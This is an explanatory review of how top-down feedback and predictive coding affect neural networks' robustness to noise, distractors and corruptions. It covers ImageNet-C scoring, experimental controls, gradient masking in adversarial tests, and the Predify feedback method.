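# Top-down expectations and the robustness of neural networks to distractors and noise

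## What distractors, noise and top-down expectations are

An artificial neural network for recognition learns from examples to turn an input, such as the brightness values of a picture's pixels, into an answer, such as the name of an object. It makes more errors when noise degrades the input or irrelevant material accompanies it. Human perception is more robust under many of these conditions. One long-standing explanation is that people use knowledge as well as their senses. For example, a reader who knows English can identify a smudged letter from the word around it. Researchers have therefore built networks in which higher-level information, such as a guess about the object or an instruction about the task, changes how the network processes the input. This information is a top-down signal, whereas bottom-up signals travel from the input towards the answer.

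### Corruptions, distractors and adversarial perturbations

A corruption is a change that degrades an input without changing the right answer. For example, adding a random amount to each pixel's grey value in an image of a handwritten 7 makes the image grainy and partly dissolves the strokes, but it still shows a 7. Blur, snow and occlusion are other corruptions. Researchers keep standard collections of corrupted images for testing. *Reconstruction-guided attention improves the robustness and shape processing of neural networks* (Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky, 2022) uses one of them, MNIST-C, which contains digits altered in 15 different ways.

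A speech recogniser may have to transcribe one person in a room where several are talking. It could transcribe any of the voices, and nothing in the sound of a second voice marks it as the wrong one, so the difficulty is in selecting the right one. A distractor is structured input that is irrelevant to the task, such as these other voices, a second object in a photograph or an unneeded sentence in a question. Distractors and corruptions overlap. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists background chatter with street noise and wind as a common acoustic corruption, and a crowd too far away for anyone to make out words acts much like noise. The difference still matters for the remedy, because knowledge of what speech usually sounds like may help a recogniser transcribe speech through hiss, but it cannot help it choose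 between two voices that both sound like ordinary speech.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes in order to make a particular network fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast with corruption in two formulas. Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for its right answer and P for probability over the test data. Corruption robustness is an average over corruptions c, each counted as often as it occurs in the world:

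average over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Adversarial robustness is the worst case over all added changes δ whose size stays below a small bound b:

minimum over δ of P( f(x + δ) = y )

A network can perform well on average across perturbations but badly in the worst case, so a result about pixel noise is not evidence about attacks. The two kinds of robustness overlap somewhat, though. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already bypassed, still made networks substantially more robust to ordinary perturbations.

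### Layers and the direction of signals

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by the weights of their connections, adds up the results, and passes on a function of the sum. In a feedforward network, the lowest layer receives the input, each layer sends signals only to the next, and the top layer produces the output.

Recurrent networks add connections that carry activity forward in time. In the usual stacked design, as Mittal, Lamb and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks*, a layer computes its new state from the current state of the layer below and its own previous state. The connection from a layer back to itself is lateral. A network with feedback also uses the state of the layer above, which must be the previous state because the higher layer has not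 yet received any input at the current step. Feedback therefore needs at least two steps, one for the input to reach the higher layer and another for that layer's resulting state to change the processing lower down.

Mittal and colleagues stress that lateral recurrence is not strictly top-down, because it involves one level of representation interacting with itself. The distinction matters in experiments because lateral connections also give a network extra steps to clean up its input, so a gain from recurrence may not come from higher-level information at all. Greco and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory robustness through top-down feedback and neural stochasticity in recurrent vision models*, list the roles that theories of the brain have proposed for top-down feedback: refining noisy input, carrying predictions and using context to resolve ambiguity.

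### A word that supports its letters

Much of this thinking goes back to a model of reading that McClelland and Rumelhart (1981) presented in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* to explain why people identify a letter more accurately in a word than alone or in a jumble of letters. The psychologist Reicher had ruled out guessing as the reason in 1969. He flashed a display, covered it with a patterned mask and then offered two letters for one of the positions. When the display was a word, both letters completed a word (as D and K would after WOR), so knowing the vocabulary did not favour either, but people were still more accurate with words.

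The model has nodes for visual features such as line segments, for each letter in each of four positions, and for 1,179 four-letter words. Features excite the letters that contain them and inhibit the rest. Letters excite the words they fit, and words inhibit one another. Active words also send feedback down to the letter nodes, exciting the letters they contain.

In their worked example, the display is WORK, with W, O and R complete and the last letter damaged so that its visible features fit K and R equally well. At first the activations of the K and R nodes rise together. WORK is the only word in the model's vocabulary that fits the whole display, and by about the fourth cycle of the simulation its node has begun to push K's activation above R's. K continues to rise towards an activation of 0.8 (the maximum is 1), while R levels off well below that because only the features support it.

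Two parameter choices limit the effect of expectation here. McClelland and Rumelhart set word-to-letter inhibition to zero, so feedback from words can strengthen a letter but never weaken one. A feature also inhibits the letters that lack it 30 times as strongly as it excites those that have it, so a single contradicting feature outweighs all the features that agree. The displayed features ruled out D, and feedback from WORD could not restore it. Expectation determined the outcome only where the displayed features fit more than one letter.

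How much word context helps people perceive letters depends on what makes the letters hard to perceive. In the experiments that McClelland and Rumelhart review, letters in words had a large advantage over letters in nonwords and single letters when the display was bright, high-contrast and followed by a patterned mask. When the letters were dim or low-contrast, or a blank field replaced the mask, the advantage over nonwords became small and single letters were perceived better than letters in words.

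### Three meanings of "top-down"

Authors use the term for signals with quite different content, and the difference decides what a given network could gain from them.

One kind of top-down expectation is a prediction of what the input should look like if the current guess about it is right. *Expectation and attention increase the integration of top-down and bottom-up signals* (Gordon, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2019) summarises predictive coding, a theory of the brain based on such predictions. In this theory, a higher level sends down a prediction of the activity in the level below it. The lower level sends up the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The higher level revises its state and predicts again until little error remains.

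A prior over answers is the probability of each answer before the present evidence comes in. To get the updated odds between two answers, Bayes' rule multiplies their prior odds by the ratio of how probable each makes the evidence. Suppose a smudged digit is twice as probable if the writer meant 7 as if the writer meant 1, but 1s are four times as common in the pile. The odds are then two to one in favour of 1, even though the visual evidence favours 7. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which a neural unit can compute. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* (McClelland, 2013) shows that a standard logistic unit computes the exact probability if its bias equals the log of the prior odds and its weights equal the logs of the evidence ratios.

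The 1981 model had something like a prior of this sort, because common words began from a higher resting level than rare ones. But the psychologist Massaro pointed out that context and visual evidence did not add on the log-odds scale in the model, although Bayes' rule requires them to and they often do in human data. Some critics concluded that signals running in both directions must distort inference. McClelland answers with a revised model that keeps the two-way signals and samples correctly from the Bayesian probabilities. Feedback can therefore support correct inference in principle, but whether training produces such feedback is an empirical question.

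Some systems combine a prediction with a prior. Mittal and colleagues describe a generative classifier as picking the answer y that maximises p(x|y)·p(y), where p(x|y) measures how well y predicts the input x and p(y) is the prior. They warn that learning to predict whole inputs is generally much harder than learning to classify them.

Finally, a task cue such as "follow the woman's voice" or "report the colour" changes which parts of the input should influence the network's answer, and therefore which parts are distractors. It need not make any input or answer more probable.

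### Expectation and attention

The last point rests on the distinction between attention and expectation, which psychologists drew rather late. In *Expectation (and attention) in visual cognition*, Summerfield and Egner say that attention prioritises what is relevant, while expectation constrains interpretation by what is likely. Rungratsameetaweemana and Serences (2019) give everyday examples in *Dissociating the impact of attention and expectation on early sensory processing*. People expect a traffic light to turn red after yellow because that is likely. Someone looking for a car in a car park attends to its colour and size to narrow down the candidates, but this doesn't make the car any more likely to be there.

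Experiments easily confound expectation with attention. In the Posner task, a cue indicates where a light will probably appear, and people respond faster and more accurately when it appears there. This could be because they expect the light in that place or because they pay more attention to it. The cue may not even improve vision, and may simply make people more willing to answer "yes" for that place.

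Counting hits (reports of a target that is present) and false alarms (reports of a target that is absent) helps to distinguish a greater readiness to say "yes" from better sensitivity (d'), the ability to separate target from non-target. Greater readiness raises both counts, while better sensitivity widens the gap between them. In one study that Rungratsameetaweemana and Serences review, cues about probability raised hits and false alarms together, whereas cues about relevance selectively lowered false alarms. In another, by Bang and Rahnev, a cue that was correct on two-thirds of trials came either before or after the stimuli. The late cue could not have changed early vision, but it had much the same effect on sensitivity as the early cue. Rungratsameetaweemana and Serences conclude that expectation acts mainly on the decision.

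That conclusion now looks too simple. A later brain-recording study, *Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure*, followed 12 people through an average of 5,750 trials each and found that the cues did affect sensory processing with practice. The definitions are also a problem, as *Action sharpens sensory representations of expected outcomes* notes that anyone who describes the effects of probability as "attentional" may be unable to separate the two. For neural networks, it is still useful to track where gains in accuracy come from. If the expected answer is usually the right one in a test, a network can gain accuracy through bias alone, without extracting anything more from the input.

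### Weighing a prior against an observation

How far should an expectation count? For one simple case there is an exact answer, which Manning, Naecker and colleagues (2023) derive in *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data*. Let the unknown be a single number, such as the speed of an object. The prior is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean ν and variance γ². The observation m equals the true value plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

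estimate = α·m + (1 − α)·ν, where α = γ² / (γ² + σ²)

Each source's weight is proportional to its precision, the inverse of its variance. Mittal and colleagues give the example of a familiar room, where expectations guide what a person does in the dark but matter much less in daylight.

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation is 2. If the observation's variance is 0.25, its precision is 4 against the prior's 1, so it gets a weight of 0.8 and the estimate is 1.6. If its variance is 4, its precision is 0.25, so its weight falls to 0.2 and the estimate is 0.4. Weighting by precision protects against noise because an extreme reading from a poor instrument hardly moves the estimate. But if the true value is 2, so that the poor instrument was right, the same rule gives an error of 1.6.

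A single reading exaggerates the damage, though. Manning and colleagues also give the spread of the estimates over many observations of the same true value. They centre on α times that value plus (1 − α)·ν, with variance α²σ². For a true value of 2 the average squared errors follow by arithmetic:

| Variance of the observation | Weight on the observation | Estimate from an observation of 2 | Average squared error with the prior | Average squared error without it |
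|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.72 | 4 |

Under heavy noise, the prior still reduces the average squared error, even though the true value lies two standard deviations from the prior mean. With a clean observation, the prior increases it slightly. The prior helps as long as the squared distance between the true value and the prior mean is less than σ² + 2γ², so a wrong expectation can still be useful, and it can be further off when there is more noise. At a true value of 3, the squared distance exceeds this limit in the noisy case, and the average squared error is 5.92 with the prior and 4 without it.

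All this assumes that the system has the right variances. If it treats a clean observation (variance 0.25) as a poor one (variance 4), the average squared error at a true value of 2 is about 2.57, ten times what the observation alone would give. Distractors break a different assumption, that the observation centres on the right value. Fog or a brick wall, the examples in Gordon and colleagues, make a signal imprecise. A second voice close to the microphone gives a precise signal from the wrong person. The rule would give that signal a large weight, and the system can exclude it only with information about which voice is relevant.

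Few neural networks contain an explicit α. Instead, training sets connection weights that play the same role, and those weights reflect how noisy the training data were and how often each thing occurred in them. *Feedback promotes efficient-coding while attenuating bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) notes that exploiting such regularities helps when the test data share them. McClelland describes a mismatch in human reading. People may rely on how common each word is in ordinary life even when an experimenter draws words from a list without regard to frequency, and a prior built into the connections is hard to discard.

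An experiment in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* poses this problem by having a network name an image that comes with a sound. On some trials the image is ambiguous and the sound resolves it, while on others the image is clear and the sound is misleading. The network gets no cue about which kind of trial it is on. For any network with top-down signals, we need to know whether it relies on them more as the input gets worse, whether its gains come from those signals, and how much its performance drops when they are wrong.

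## How robustness is tested and compared

### Experimental designs

The simplest way to test robustness is to degrade a trained network's test inputs by increasing amounts and record the errors. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, do this with Gaussian noise. They raise the noise from zero to the natural spread of each input feature, in steps of a hundredth of that spread, and plot the average squared error at each step as a robustness curve. The curve measures how much the network's error grows under that kind of noise, but it doesn't explain why the error grows and can't predict the curve for blur. Levene and Harris also warn that robustness is uninformative when a network performs poorly to begin with. For example, a network that answers "7" to every image is perfectly stable under noise.

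A distractor test adds structured content to an image. For one set of test images, *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) pastes assorted image patches over photographs, and the network still has to name the main object in each. The patches hide parts of the object and also supply evidence for wrong answers, so a low score alone doesn't show which effect caused the errors. Plain grey patches of the same size in the same places would help separate the two effects, because they hide just as much but depict nothing.

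To study expectations, experimenters make some stimuli more frequent than others. A network can then become more accurate just by favoring the frequent stimulus. Testing the same network on equal numbers of each stimulus removes this advantage, and reversing the frequencies shows how much the learned expectation reduces accuracy when it is wrong. Counts of hits and false alarms show whether sensitivity also changed. Cues can set expectations on each trial, and comparing trials with valid, invalid and no cues separates the benefit of a correct cue from the harm of an incorrect one.

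An ablation switches off the feedback connections of a trained network and tests it again. If accuracy on noisy images drops, the trained network depended on its feedback. The drop doesn't show that feedback made the network robust, because a network trained without feedback might have learned to do equally well by other means. Also, the remaining layers were trained with feedback as part of their input, so removing it can push their activity to values that never occurred in training.

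In an ablation that did not involve feedback, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, scored the units in the first layer of a trained image network by how much corruption changed their output. They then switched off either the more stable half or the less stable half. To compensate for the disturbance this caused, they trained a new final layer on clean images before testing. Accuracy fell less from clean to corrupted images when the more stable half remained. However, a new final layer can compensate for only part of the disturbance, so a separate network trained without the connections being studied gives a fuller comparison.

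### ImageNet-C and its two scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the most widely used test set of corrupted images, ImageNet-C, from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It has 15 main corruption types:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
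- digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 conditions.

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Write E(s, c) for the percentage of wrong answers under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error of a network f is

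CE(f, c) = [sum over s of E(s, c) for f] / [sum over s of E(s, c) for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. An mCE of 76.7 means that a network makes on average about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 76.7% of the images wrong.

A network with a low mCE may simply be a better classifier that also happens to do better on bad images. The relative version therefore subtracts each network's error on clean images first:

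Relative CE(f, c) = [sum over s of (E(s, c) − E(clean)) for f] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The two scores can disagree, as in this invented example with a single corruption, where the older network plays AlexNet's part:

| | Clean error | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of errors | Sum of added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older network | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 275 | 75 |
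| Newer network | 20% | 30% | 38% | 46% | 54% | 62% | 230 | 130 |

The newer network makes fewer errors at every severity, and its corruption error is 230/275, or about 84%. But corruption adds a total of 130 points of error to the newer network and only 75 to the older one, so the newer network's relative corruption error is about 173%. Its lead over the older network shrinks from 20 points on clean images to 3 at the highest severity.

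Real networks show the same pattern in a milder form. ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. It beats AlexNet on all 15 corruptions and has an mCE of 76.7, but its relative mCE is 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent progress from AlexNet to ResNet came from better accuracy, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

The mCE suits someone choosing a classifier for bad weather, because it reflects total errors. The relative score is more relevant to whether feedback protects a network from noise, but it penalises networks that are accurate on clean images. If corruption made the images unrecognisable, both networks in the example would be wrong nearly every time. The newer one would then lose about 80 points and the older one about 60, only because the newer one started higher. Comparisons are easiest to interpret when clean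 accuracy is about the same. DenseNet-121, for example, is slightly worse than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% error) but has a better mCE (73.4), so clean accuracy can't explain its advantage.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured stability separately. They made short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, and counted how often the network's answer changed. When the image gradually changed size, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. VGG networks, an older family, made more errors than ResNets on corrupted images but could be at least as stable. The distinction between stability and accuracy matters for top-down signals because a strong expectation could keep a wrong answer stable.

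### Controls for a claim about feedback

When a network with feedback is compared with one without it on ImageNet-C, the two need the same number of parameters. Feedback connections have weights of their own, so the network with feedback may be larger, and size alone improves robustness. When Hendrycks and Dietterich replaced DenseNet-121 with the larger DenseNet-161, the mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 73.4 to 66.4. Going from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 lowered it from 68.2 to 62.2.

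The feedforward network used for comparison also needs about the same amount of computation as the network with feedback. A network with feedback processes each image over several steps, and extra layers can give a feedforward network as many operations. If the experimenter draws new noise at every step, the network with feedback can reduce the noise by averaging, with or without help from higher layers. Averaging four independent noisy copies of an image, for example, halves the standard deviation of the noise. Showing the same noisy image at every step prevents this.

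Since lateral connections can also clean up an input, the comparison should include a lateral-only network that runs for the same number of steps. If it does as well as the network with feedback, the top-down signal was unnecessary.

Researchers should also train each version several times from different random seeds, which set the initial weights and other chance elements of training, because robustness can vary between seeds much more than ordinary accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reviews a study by Picard in which 50 seeds of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of only 0.1% in accuracy on ImageNet. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) also compared 50 trainings of ResNet-50 and found differences on ImageNet-C that standard test accuracy did not predict. It also tested ten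 classifiers of eye disease that differed only in the seed of their final training stage, and their performance varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

The most extreme figures are for certified robustness, which counts an input only if there is a proof that no small change to it alters the answer. Across ten seeds, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between the best seed and the worst. Because chance can produce differences this large, comparing one run with feedback to one run without it gives weak evidence. Reporting the best seed weakens the evidence further, since a seed that does well on one test set may have no advantage on the next.

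Researchers should not use the test corruptions to choose settings such as the strength of feedback. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on them and supply four others for development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation. Training on the test distortions can raise accuracy greatly. To check that their distorted images were still recognisable, Li and colleagues trained a large image network further on the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on photographs covered with stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on photographs broken into bent vertical lines, but hardly changed on clean images. Choosing one setting on the test corruptions leaks far less information than training on them, but it also inflates measured robustness.

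### Networks that depend on their training noise

Training with noise is a common way to make a network robust, so both networks in a comparison should get the same amount. Training noise can also affect how much noise a network performs best with at test time. In *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026) trained recurrent networks with random noise in the units and then varied the noise during testing. Many did best with noise close to the training level, although they should have done best without noise if it had only regularised training.

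What mattered was where the noise entered. A unit's activation function f turns its summed input into its activity, and the noise can come before or after this step:

noise inside: new state = (1 − γ)·old state + γ·f(input + noise)

noise outside: new state = (1 − γ)·old state + γ·(f(input) + noise)

γ sets how fast the state changes. On simple tasks that involved computing a function, such as the sine of a number, networks trained with enough noise inside f performed best at test with about the same level of noise. Those trained with noise outside f performed best with none. Networks trained with noise inside f also performed best with noise when they steered through a maze, tracked a position or performed a set of tasks from cognitive neuroscience, although the best level was somewhat below the training level in the last two. A feedforward network showed the same effect.

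A single unit shows why removing noise after training can shift a network's answers in a consistent direction. Suppose the unit is a rectifier, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. If the input is 0 and the noise is equally often +1 and −1, the unit outputs 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The rest of the network adjusts to that average during training, but the output falls to 0 when the noise is removed. With an input of 5, the outputs are 6 and 4, so the average is 5, the same as without noise.

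Training pushes units towards the threshold, where this dependence arises, because the rectifier also dampens noise there. In the example, it reduces the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. Noise added after the activation function is not dampened, so those networks lack this pressure. Eckstein and Srinivasan call the result overfitting to the training noise. They distinguish it from stochastic resonance, in which noise helps a weak signal cross a threshold.

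A comparison could mislead if only the network with feedback was trained with internal noise. As the test noise rises from zero, that network's error might fall because conditions are getting closer to those of its training, while the other network's error grows. That would look like robustness from feedback. Testing both networks at a range of noise levels, including zero, reveals the problem. Eckstein and Srinivasan added noise to the units and did not test noisy images. Noisy images could have a similar effect, because image noise reaches the first layer before its activation function, but the size of that effect is unknown.

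The result also weakens the usual inference from ablations, that a drop in performance means the removed part carried useful information. Removing this noise made the networks worse even though it carried no information about the task. Removing feedback could likewise hurt performance because the other layers had adjusted to its steady contribution. Replacing the feedback with its average over many images, or with feedback from a different image, would test whether its content matters.

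### Gradient masking

In an adversarial test, a weak attack can make a fragile network look robust. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, changing every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back within the permitted bound whenever the total change exceeds it. When the gradient is uninformative, a problem called gradient masking, these attacks fail even though harmful changes exist.

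An attack can fail for purely numerical reasons. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on networks for reading ballots, describes classifiers so confident that their two output probabilities were often exactly 1 and 0. The limits of floating-point arithmetic then made the gradient zero, so the attack had no direction to follow. Changing the loss function that the attack is designed to increase fixed this without changing the network.

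Brain-inspired components can also mask gradients. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), a filter modelled on electrical connections in the retina processed images before they reached the classifier. When the researchers rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it, the FGSM and PGD attacks both succeeded. The perturbations resembled those that fool an unprotected network.

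*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) describes a related problem in networks that learn through random feedback matrices, which carry error signals during training rather than expectations about the input. Gradients computed through these matrices are a poor guide for constructing attacks, so tests that use standard attacks may overestimate robustness. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks so that it learns to withstand them, then prepares it only for weak ones.

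One way to check a defence is to enlarge the change an attacker may make to the image. With a large enough bound, the attacker could replace the image altogether, so a defence that still holds is suspect. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied this check to defences that compress an image to remove perturbations. All but one failed under a 400-step PGD attack with a large bound, and the paper attributes the exception's apparent robustness to gradient masking. Failure at a large bound makes robustness at a small one more credible but doesn't prove it. An attack that does worse as the bound grows is also a warning sign, because a larger bound allows every change that a smaller one does.

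For a network with feedback, the attacker has to compute the gradient through every processing step and through the feedback connections. If the network contains random noise, each gradient reflects only one sample of that noise, so the attacker should average over many gradients. Perturbations computed on a different network offer a further check, because gradient masking in the network under test doesn't affect how they are computed.

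### Robustness without feedback

Feedback also needs to be compared with simpler ways of improving robustness, such as data augmentation. This alters the training images, for example by distorting their colours or blending two of them, so that the network learns to tolerate variation. Yang and colleagues tested several kinds of augmentation on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-C̄, a later set with ten other corruptions. The modern recipe in the table combines several augmentations with other refinements and much longer training.

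| Network and training | Clean accuracy | mCE on ImageNet-C | mCE on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix (mixes altered copies of an image) | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| ResNet-50 with Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 76.7% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 84.0% | 53.6 | 53.1 |

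None of these networks has feedback. The modern recipe lowers ResNet-50's mCE by about ten points, so the basic version is a weak baseline for a feedback network. The recipe barely helped the small MobileNetV2, whose mCE on ImageNet-C went from 86.2 to 86.1. In the same study, imitating biology helped less than the recipe helped ResNet-50. VOneNet, whose first stage simulates the primary visual cortex, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 40.3%, and another design with a biologically inspired first stage lowered it to 37.5%.

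A new method might also correct the same errors that augmentation already corrects. Yang and colleagues tested their own method for this. It keeps the first-layer units that corruption affects least and replaces the rest with altered copies of them. The method lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 4.3 points with basic training, 4.7 with AugMix and 5.0 with the modern recipe, so its benefit on ImageNet-C adds to theirs. It also lowered clean accuracy by just over one point each time. On ImageNet-C̄, however, adding the method to AugMix slightly worsened mCE, from 74.8 to 75.4. A claim about feedback therefore needs to be tested both on top of augmentation and on a second set of corruptions.

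Pretraining on very large image collections improves robustness further. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an image encoder with 7 billion parameters that learns from images without human labels. With the encoder frozen and only a simple classifier trained on ImageNet, it reached 88.4% clean accuracy and a corruption error of 19.6 on ImageNet-C. Clean accuracy does not determine robustness even at this level, since two encoders trained on images with text were slightly more accurate on clean images but less robust. PEcore had 89.3% clean accuracy and a corruption error of 22.7, and SigLIP 2 had 89.1% and 30.0.

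Li and colleagues question what such scores mean. They found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION-400M, a collection of images from the web, so training on such data may already have exposed a network to the test corruptions. Their own test set, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that are much rarer online, including the stickers and vertical lines. Networks with similar scores on ImageNet-C had widely different scores on LAION-C.

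They also tested 19 people on the distorted images. The best networks far outperformed the best human observer on stickers, overlaid geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. On the other three distortions, people and the best networks performed similarly, though people did better than every network at the strongest level of vertical lines. Human performance is therefore no longer a reliable upper limit for these tests. When an ordinary network does worse than people, that is weak evidence that its lack of feedback is the cause.

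## Feedback that predicts the activity of lower layers

The neuroscientists Rao and Ballard proposed the standard model of predictive coding in 1999. It starts with a layer whose activity r represents possible causes of an image I. Feedback weights U turn r into a predicted image, U·r. A still higher layer predicts r itself, and r_td stands for this top-down prediction. With the weights fixed, the network changes r to reduce the total error

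E = a·(I − U·r)² + b·(r − r_td)²

where a and b set how much each error counts. The first error pushes r towards values that account for the image, and the second pulls it towards what the higher layer predicts. If r is a single number and U is 1, E is smallest at r = (a·I + b·r_td)/(a + b). This is the same weighted average as in the Gaussian example above, with a and b as the precisions of the observation and the prior. A network with suitable values of a and b would therefore rely more on its predictions when the image is noisy. Most of the networks below use fixed coefficients in place of a and b, so their results depend on how the researchers chose them.

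### Predify's update rule

*Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) presents a software package that adds predictive feedback to a trained image classifier. The classifier is divided into a chain of blocks, each containing one or more layers. The image is e₀, the activity of the first block is e₁, and so on. Each block gets a decoder, a set of feedback connections that predicts the activity of the block below. The classifier's weights stay frozen while the decoders learn to reconstruct this activity after a single forward pass. The decoders train on clean ImageNet images without labels.

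At test time, an image first passes through the classifier in the ordinary way, which sets the activity of every block. The network then updates the blocks from the bottom up, once per timestep, while the image stays the same:

new eₙ = β·F(eₙ₋₁) + λ·dₙ + (1 − β − λ)·eₙ − α·∇εₙ₋₁

- The feedforward term, β·F(eₙ₋₁), applies the classifier's original computation F to the newly updated activity of the block below.
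- The feedback term, λ·dₙ, uses the prediction dₙ that the block above made at the previous timestep.
- The memory term, (1 − β − λ)·eₙ, retains part of the block's old activity.
- The error-correction term, −α·∇εₙ₋₁, uses the mean squared error εₙ₋₁ of the block's own prediction of the block below. The gradient ∇ shows how this error changes with eₙ, so subtracting it moves eₙ towards values that predict the block below better.

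Setting β to zero removes the separate feedforward term and gives Rao and Ballard's model. Choksi and colleagues kept the term because it made training more stable.

For a small example, suppose each block has one unit. The input is 2 and the first block passes it on unchanged, so e₁ is 2 after the first pass. The second block predicts that e₁ should be 1. The first block's decoder multiplies by 0.9, so it reconstructs the input as 1.8. The squared error is 0.04, and its gradient is 2 × (1.8 − 2) × 0.9 = −0.36. With the package authors' preset coefficients, β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the update is:

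| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.8 × 2 | 1.6 |
| Feedback | 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 |
| Memory | 0.1 × 2 | 0.2 |
| Error correction | −0.01 × (−0.36) | 0.0036 |
| New e₁ | | 1.9036 |

If the clean input was 1 and noise raised it to 2, the feedback term has moved e₁ in the right direction. The error-correction term has moved it slightly in the wrong direction, because it adjusts e₁ to reproduce the noisy input.

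If the input and the prediction stayed fixed, repeated updates would bring e₁ to (β·2 + λ·1)/(β + λ), or about 1.89, ignoring the small error correction. The prediction's weight in this result is λ/(β + λ), which is one-ninth for the preset coefficients. The memory term affects only how quickly the activity settles.

### Predify on noisy images

Choksi and colleagues added this feedback to two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 (five blocks) and EfficientNetB0 (eight blocks). At timestep 0 each network gives exactly the same answers as the original classifier, so any later change in accuracy comes from the updates. With the preset coefficients, they measured accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise before the updates and after 15 timesteps:

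| Standard deviation of the noise | VGG16, timestep 0 | VGG16, timestep 15 | EfficientNetB0, timestep 0 | EfficientNetB0, timestep 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.5 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1.0 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

VGG16 gained between 1.5 and 3 percentage points of accuracy at every noise level and lost almost no accuracy on clean images. EfficientNetB0 gained 6.6 points under the heaviest noise but lost accuracy on clean images and at a noise level of 0.5. The updates thus helped EfficientNetB0 only when the noise was strong enough to make most of its answers wrong.

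The updates also brought the activity of every block closer to its activity for the clean version of the same image, although the decoders were never trained on noisy images. The reconstructed images moved only slightly closer to the clean ones. At a noise level of 1.0, the mean squared distance fell from 0.898 to 0.842 in VGG16 and from 0.486 to 0.482 in EfficientNetB0. Since EfficientNetB0 gained more accuracy than VGG16, cleaner pixels can't be the main reason for its improvement. Changes in the higher blocks are a more likely cause.

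On ImageNet-C, the preset coefficients reduced errors for several of the noise corruptions (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle). They did not improve the mean corruption error over all 19 corruptions (the main 15 and the four development corruptions).

Choksi and colleagues then tuned the coefficients on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, using 2,000 images for VGG16 and 4,050 for EfficientNetB0. They chose values that gave a low classification error averaged over four timesteps, so the tuning required labels. With these coefficients, the mean corruption error of both networks fell below that of the original classifiers. Part of this improvement comes from conditions similar to the tuning images, because Gaussian noise is one of the 19 test corruptions and closely resembles three others. But the tuning images included no blur, fog or compression, and with the preset coefficients,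 gains on additive noise alone had not been enough to improve the average.

For VGG16, tuning raised the prediction's eventual weight, λ/(β + λ), from one-ninth to one-fifth in the three lowest blocks. For EfficientNetB0, the tuned weights follow no clear order from block to block. The weight is about 25% in the fifth block and less than 13% in every other block.

The feedback also lowered the mean corruption error of an EfficientNetB0 that other researchers had already made robust by training it on adversarial images. This test reused the coefficients from the ordinary EfficientNetB0, so the improvement did not depend on tuning for the robust network. The appendix is inconsistent about the noise used for tuning, giving its standard deviation as 0.25 when describing this test and 0.5 elsewhere.

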